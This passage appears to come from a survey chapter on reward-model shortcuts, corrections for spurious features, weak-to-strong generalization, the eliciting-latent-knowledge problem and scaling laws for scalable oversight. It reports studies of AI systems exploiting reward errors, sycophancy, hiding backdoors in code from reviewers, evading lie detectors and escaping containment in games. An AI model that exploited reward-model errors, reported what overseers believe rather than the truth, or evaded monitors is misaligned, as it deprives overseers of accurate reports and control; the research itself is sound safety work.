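The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost almost as much accuracy to style as INF-ORM did. More than half of its lead on the hard pairs also appears when the styles match, so it mostly judged content better. (The paper's text puts INF-ORM's drop at 36 points, but its own figures give 26.)

In both model families, the drop shrank as models trained on the curated data grew, but the data mattered at least as much as size. The new Skywork model scored 37 points higher on the hard pairs than the old one, with both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Increasing model size from 1 to 8 billion parameters on the curated data raised accuracy by 29 points.

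With the older data, style misled the 27-billion-parameter model more than the 8-billion one. This is weak evidence because they have different base models, but it suggests that the training data can determine whether a larger model relies less on style. A small drop on RM-Bench doesn't prove that a model ignores style. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork's newer Qwen3 models give lower scores to correct answers for being wordy, an error that RM-Bench's hard pairs don't penalize.

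### Surface features in preference labels

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the dataset used to train the older Skywork models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, that answer was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The researchers then tested how reward models respond when a single feature changes. A language model rewrote an answer to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Because both versions had been rewritten, rewriting couldn't explain a difference in their scores. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

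Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. The strong preference for lists largely matched human judgment, and the models' scores differed from the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half. The average disagreement rate over all five features was 39.4%.

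A weak pattern in the labels may therefore become a strong preference in the model, as seems to have happened with jargon. The base models may already have had some of these preferences, though, so the experiment doesn't prove that the labels caused them.

Bharadwaj's method requires someone to name a feature before testing for it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for features. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. To check whether a classifier uses a pattern, they remove it from a text while preserving the text's meaning, then measure how the prediction changes.

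On MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. The two models are similar in size and learned the task from the same examples. RoBERTa's longer pretraining probably explains the difference, as it did in Tu's experiments.

Ravuru and Srivastava also found surface patterns that predict the preferred answers in RewardBench 2, but didn't test whether reward models use them. If they do, part of a high score on that benchmark could come from shortcuts.

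### Adding comparisons that break the link

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on comparisons in which only the rejected answer had the spurious feature. They made these comparisons by taking pairs where neither answer had the feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected one.

In the 1,000-pair example, the ideal weight on length is about 1.39. Adding 600 pairs in which the longer answer loses brings the weight to zero. Subsampling the majority group would do the same, but would leave only 400 pairs. Adding 1,000 pairs in which the longer answer loses, instead of 600, overcorrects. The longer answer then wins 800 times and loses 1,200 times, so the weight becomes $\ln(800/1{,}200) \approx -0.41$ and the model penalizes length.

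The results were mixed. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models hadn't favored lists or flattery more than people did, so training against them overcorrected. Average scores on RewardBench barely changed, so a developer watching only that benchmark would have missed these changes.

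A developer can't write such comparisons for a spurious feature that nobody has noticed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start instead from the qualities that ought to matter:

1. For each question, a strong language model lists the qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy. This list is the rubric.
2. A language model rewrites the rejected answer to improve one of these qualities, or the chosen answer to worsen one, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins the new comparison.
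3. The researchers attach an unrelated question to a pair of answers and label the pair a tie. In one case, two answers about a Renaissance comedy get a question about computer cables.
4. They filter out failed rewrites and train on the original and new comparisons together.

The ties discourage the model from using features that have nothing to do with the question. If $d$ is the gap between the two scores, the usual loss for a tie is

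$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d).$$

The average loss on these pairs is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. A model that gives the longer answer two extra points on every question therefore has a higher loss, so training on these pairs discourages that habit even if no label identifies length as the problem.

A model could also lower this loss by ignoring length only when both answers are off topic, and a larger model would presumably learn that distinction more easily. However, the method improved best-of-n selection, where the answers are on topic, so its effect doesn't seem limited to off-topic answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.3%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. Some of this improvement may come from the strong language model that wrote the rubrics, since its judgments become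 training data.

### What ten times more comparisons buys

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from a simple model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, the improvement over the original policy can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

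Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL budget, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The square root and the logarithm arise because the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a larger KL budget doesn't help without enough comparisons.

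If the KL budget is large enough, the improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$:

| Comparisons | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Increase from ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | – |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 4.01 | 8% |

By this rule, doubling the improvement that 10,000 comparisons give would take $10^{16}$ of them.

The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labeled up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve accounted for 99.2%, 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation in the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

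So returns diminished at all three sizes. These percentages describe the shape of each curve, not its height, so we can't use them to work out how many extra comparisons would match the benefit of a larger model. We can't use the theory for this either, because it treats the quality of each answer as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Larger pretrained models presumably help by generalizing from the answers in their data to new ones, which is impossible under that assumption.

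The experiment also added data in a favorable way. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so ten times more comparisons meant ten times more prompts. Extra comparisons on the same prompts might help less. As in Gao's experiment, the labels contained no systematic errors. The results for length were more hopeful in Wang and colleagues' forum experiment, where accuracy on pairs in which the shorter answer won kept rising each time the data doubled.

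### When one bias replaces another

Spurious features correlate with one another, so removing one from the reward can push a policy towards the next. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a penalty on length. A Llama policy with 3 billion parameters trained on the score

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $r$ comes from Skywork's new 8-billion Llama reward model, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ is 0, 4 or 8. The researchers did four runs at each setting.

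| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But when the policy had to produce its own answer, it became more confident and less often right. According to the paper, expressions of doubt lengthen answers and reward models tend to score them low, so dropping them both reduces the penalty and raises the score. This probably explains the rise in confidence, but the much larger fall in accuracy may have another cause, such as the policy leaving out useful reasoning steps.

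Length can also be linked to sycophancy. The researchers collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty would therefore slightly favor sycophantic replies, but sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training runs.

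Ordinary test sets can't detect this kind of failure. The paper proves that a successful correction and a harmful one can produce identical scores on fixed answers, even if the test includes the true reward. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same, and changing only the starting policy changes whether the correction helps or harms. Policies of different sizes are different starting policies, so a correction that works for a small policy could fail for a larger one.

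To find out whether correcting one spurious feature leads to reliance on another, a developer has to optimize a policy against the corrected reward and measure other features as well as the corrected one. None of the 30 published studies that the paper surveys reports enough to rule out this substitution. When the researchers re-tested one published correction for length, the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

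### Results by model size

Liu et al. and Aouad et al. report how reward models of several sizes performed with the same data. Bharadwaj et al. studied models of four sizes trained on the same comparisons but averaged their results, so we can't tell whether the largest relied less on surface features or was easier to correct. The length-penalty experiment used one policy size and one reward model, and UNMASK's tests of which features a model actually uses covered only BERT and RoBERTa. The main gains reported for causal rubrics come from comparing training methods, not model sizes.

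Better data could make size unimportant only if it helped small models more than large ones, and there is little sign of that in Skywork's results. Training on the curated data raised the average benchmark score by about 8 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 8 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 17 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with other reward models on the same or a closely related base.

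## Supervising systems stronger than their supervisors

Careful labeling works only if people can tell which answer is better, and they may be unable to check a long program from a model that codes far better than they do. A reward model that learns from their labels might judge better than they can, or it might repeat their mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found that large "student" models outperformed the small models that had labeled their training data. Larger students also copied fewer of the labeling mistakes than smaller students did. But in reward modeling, the students made only about a tenth of the improvement that correct labels would have allowed.

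### Small models in place of people

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used small models in place of human raters. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy served as a ceiling for the student.

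Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude.

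| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Fell |
| Reward modeling with ChatGPT data | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Changed little |

The share of the gap recovered can fall while students improve, because the ceiling rises too. In another test, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs for two stronger networks with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% out of a possible 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% out of a possible 74.9%. The stronger student thus recovered 42% of its gap, compared with 58% for the other. Results were worse in chess, where accuracy levelled off as students grew, and some students with very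 weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language questions by adding a term to the loss that favors the student's own confident answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the supervisor's label, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when two predictions disagree. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 early in training. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with this loss, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

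Reward modeling was harder to improve. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, helped in chess but not here. First training the student to write the answers in the comparison data, regardless of which ones people preferred, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the share of the performance gap recovered.

### How many mistakes the students copied

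Suppose a supervisor answers a share $a$ of yes-or-no questions correctly. A student gives the same answer as the supervisor on a share $c$ of those questions, and on a share $e$ of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The student's accuracy is then

$$ac + (1-a)(1-e).$$

If $a$ is 70% and $c$ is 95%, a student that copies 70% of the supervisor's mistakes is right 75.5% of the time, and one that copies half of them is right 81.5% of the time.

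On the language questions, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels and Burns and colleagues didn't stop their training early. In chess and reward modeling, larger students also agreed with the supervisor less often overall. So greater capacity alone doesn't make a model reproduce its labelers more faithfully. Still, students of every size copied some mistakes, and their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

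The copying increased during training. In reward modeling, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of a single pass through the data. Since a single pass keeps a model from memorizing individual labels, the student was evidently learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have increased the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and about 15 on the language questions. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

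### Mistakes that are easy to predict

Larger models tended to copy wrong labels more in the experiments with deliberately corrupted preferences. Those labels followed a simple cue, but a small model's mistakes may not follow a pattern that a larger model can easily learn. Burns and colleagues simulated different kinds of error to test whether this difference matters.

The researchers took the internal features that one mid-sized model computes for science questions and trained simple classifiers on some or all of them. A student with all the features could reproduce a supervisor that had only some, and these students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, at the same error rates, the students became much more accurate than their labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor's labels, the student ended up about as accurate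 as the original labels, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

They also chose which labels to flip in the language datasets while keeping the error rate the same. The share recovered varied greatly depending on which labels were flipped. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the mistakes much sooner than they learned a real supervisor's. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

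The most extreme test added the supervisor's opinion to the end of every question, so a student could fit the labels just by repeating it. The share recovered averaged 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original questions. The confidence term raised it to only 4.6%, with large differences between tasks. This is much like sycophancy in a reward model whose raters always side with the user.

Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be closer to this test than to their main experiments. Their students had no special training in predicting small models, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are likely to get very good at predicting what people think. A larger model might therefore copy more of a person's mistakes, even if it copies fewer of a small model's. They also note that pretraining text contains human answers to many of their questions, which probably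 made the correct answers easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this second concern, since its students had never seen labels for photographs.

### Reward models since 2023

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the experiment with open reward models. Llama models with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion labeled comparisons for 8-billion-parameter students from the same families. The researchers tested the students on their training dataset and on other preference datasets.

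Students' gains on the datasets they were trained on did not reliably carry over to other datasets. One Qwen3 student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from its own harmlessness dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. With the confidence method, another student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling model on its own dataset, but did worse than its supervisor on other data. A percentage that large means the ceiling model was barely better than the supervisor, so dividing by the tiny gap inflated the result.

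Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal features towards quirks of one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving those features away from their pretrained values. On one unfamiliar dataset, this raised the student's lead over its supervisor from 0.60 points to 4.41. But a student trained this way on HelpSteer3, a newer version of HelpSteer2, beat its supervisor by 4.69 points on one other dataset and lost to it by 2.61 on another. Some of this difference may reflect different tastes among the people who labeled the datasets. The study used one student size per family, so it can't show whether a larger student would transfer better.

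Theorists have since offered several explanations for why students can outperform their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that earlier theories attributed to the student (greater capacity, stronger or different regularization, and early stopping) and questions whether the student needs any of them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies reward learning and treats the weak labels as a way to draw out features that the strong model already has.

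*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses a simplified model to study when a student's error can fall at a faster rate than its supervisor's. If the supervisor is poorly tuned and its error comes mostly from chance variation in its training data, a well-chosen student can always achieve this. If the error is mostly bias, the student can do so only in some settings. If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student can't. This agrees with the results from simulated errors, where students removed random mistakes much more easily than predictable ones.

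The basic result has held up, but the worry about human mistakes is unresolved. None of these newer studies used human labelers whose errors the researchers could identify and compare across student sizes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), which applies the idea to agents, acknowledges that a strong model could learn a weak one's easy errors and even its misalignment, but didn't test this because suitable data wasn't available.

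### What is true and what a person would believe

The worry about imitation comes from an older theoretical argument. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given plan is carried out, and people approve plans whose forecasts look good. The footage could still appear to show the diamond after someone has swapped it for a fake. The predictor would probably have to represent the swap internally to forecast such footage correctly.

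The authors therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

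Both give the same answers when people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss on those examples. Their answers differ when the footage is misleading. If the training labels contain a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it makes the same mistake. In terms of shortcuts, a person's belief is a spurious feature that matches the truth on nearly all the training examples.

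Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and reject a method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that training could select a human simulator, but not how likely this is. They were fairly hopeful, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### How size could favor either one

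A penalty on complexity should help the direct translator at first, because it only needs to locate a few concepts, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But that model of human reasoning stays the same size however large the predictor gets. If a larger predictor represents the world in ways further from human concepts, translation becomes more complicated and can eventually incur a larger penalty than simulation.

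A penalty on computing time could have the opposite effect. The human simulator has to work out what a person would infer, while the translator can reuse the predictor's computation, an advantage that may grow as the predictor gets larger. The penalty helps only if the training questions require difficult inference. On easy questions, simulating a person takes a fixed amount of work, which may be less than searching through a huge predictor.

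The amount of data also matters, which we can illustrate with invented numbers by counting bits as Marty and colleagues did for shortcuts. If people make predictable mistakes on 5% of questions, a truthful reporter that allows for this error rate needs about 0.29 bits per label to account for the mistakes, and a perfect human simulator needs none. If the simulator takes 900,000 more bits to describe, the truthful reporter has the shorter total description up to about 3.1 million labels. If pretraining has already taught the model what people believe, the simulator might take only 9,000 extra bits, and its total would become shorter at about 31,000 labels. This is why a larger model's knowledge of people could matter as much as its knowledge of the facts.

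Greater size therefore favors truthful answers when it makes the facts easier to extract from the model than the supervisor's mistakes. This is probably the case when a small model supervises a large one. It is much less clear when people supervise a language model trained on human writing.

One reply is that networks may naturally form concepts like ours, which would keep translation simple at any size. Another is to compare a reporter's answers across similar situations, since a human simulator might report a problem in one case and miss it in a nearly identical case where the problem is harder to see. Christiano and colleagues think such checks could help but aren't sure they would be enough, because a false account can also be consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The center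 objects that a reporter could vary its answers at random among those a person would find possible.

Burns and colleagues tested whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language questions, large models often did well after training only on easy examples.

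More encouragingly, fine-tuning a student on flawed labels from a weak supervisor made the right answers easier to find in the student's internal features, even though its own answers included many of the supervisor's mistakes. A linear classifier trained on those features with correct labels was right 72% of the time before the fine-tuning and 78% after it. Fully fine-tuning the student on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. A modest number of trustworthy labels might then be enough to recover much of what the student represents.

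### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models can check stronger ones that are trying to win against them. They had many language models play four games in both roles, overseer and opponent, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

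$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then fitted lines to show how these ratings change with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means people would prefer the weaker model's answer about 9% of the time.

| Game | Overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden opponent | Overseer | 13.5% |
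| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer checks a program for hidden behavior | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor contains an AI in a simulated crisis | Overseer | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The success rate generally falls further as the gap grows.

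The percentages come from the fitted lines and assume that developers divide the gap into the best number of steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Oversight works only if every step succeeds. Suppose that ability helps both roles equally and that an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time. If the opponent is 400 points stronger, the overseer wins 50% of the time. Dividing that gap into two steps of 200 points gives a 76% chance of success at each step and a 58% chance that both succeed. With four steps of 100 points, the chance is 85% at each step and 52% for all four. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

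The games are a rough guide at best. The opponents followed instructions to play a role, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from doing it. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because their programs more often worked, and the reviewer was no more likely to miss the hidden behavior in a working program. Engels and colleagues didn't train any model on the overseers' verdicts, so the games show how often supervision fails but not whether a model would learn from the failures.

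These results suggest where a stronger supervisor would help. Overseers improved with general ability in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, while opponents in Debate and Wargames gained almost nothing from it. In Backdoor Code, overseers' ratings hardly rose with general ability, so a more capable reviewer would have helped little.

### When to enlarge the reward model with the policy

A larger reward model should help when the small one limits the result because it can't follow the answers, can't judge quality and so relies on length, or gives meaningless scores to unfamiliar text. In Nemotron-Cascade, answer length stayed stable with the largest reward model, while the smallest one encouraged padding. This benefit can carry over to stronger policies only if the labels are right about the kinds of answers those policies write, or at least if their errors are hard to predict.

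Enlarging the reward model is riskier when raters repeatedly make the same mistake, especially on difficult answers, which become more common as the policy improves. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 pairs, 100 of which raters label wrongly.

| Reward model | Matches the 900 correct labels | Copies the 100 mistakes | Agrees with the labels | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
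| Smaller | 810 | 60 | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| Larger, mistakes hard to predict | 864 | 40 | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Larger, mistakes easy to predict | 864 | 90 | 95.4% | 87.4% |

Both larger models pick the better answer more often than the smaller one. But when the mistakes are easy to predict, the larger model is wrong on 90 of the 100 mislabeled pairs instead of 60, and a policy optimized against it can exploit those errors. That larger model would also score highest when validated on the same raters' labels.

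To tell these cases apart, a developer can have experts with more time and better tools relabel a sample, then compare how often reward models of two sizes repeat the ordinary raters' mistakes. If raters are wrong 10% of the time, relabeling 1,000 pairs should turn up about 100 mistakes, enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the table. The sample should include answers from the strongest policy and comparisons from more than one source, because Le's students transferred poorly. The developer can also use the sample to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues call stopping by correct labels cheating, since nobody would have such labels for tasks beyond human ability, but developers can get them for many current tasks, though they are expensive.

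If a larger model repeats more of the mistakes in its labels, the money is better spent on improving the labels. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an experiment on oversight with a lie detector that caught 99% of lies. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. It fell reliably with model size only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

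Weak supervisors can also contribute written criticism rather than a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model's criticism helped a stronger one revise its answers, even on competition mathematics, where the weaker model solved 40% of the problems by itself and the stronger one 72%. Poor criticism helped less. A strong model can check a written objection before acting on it, whereas a preference label alone gives it no reasons to check.
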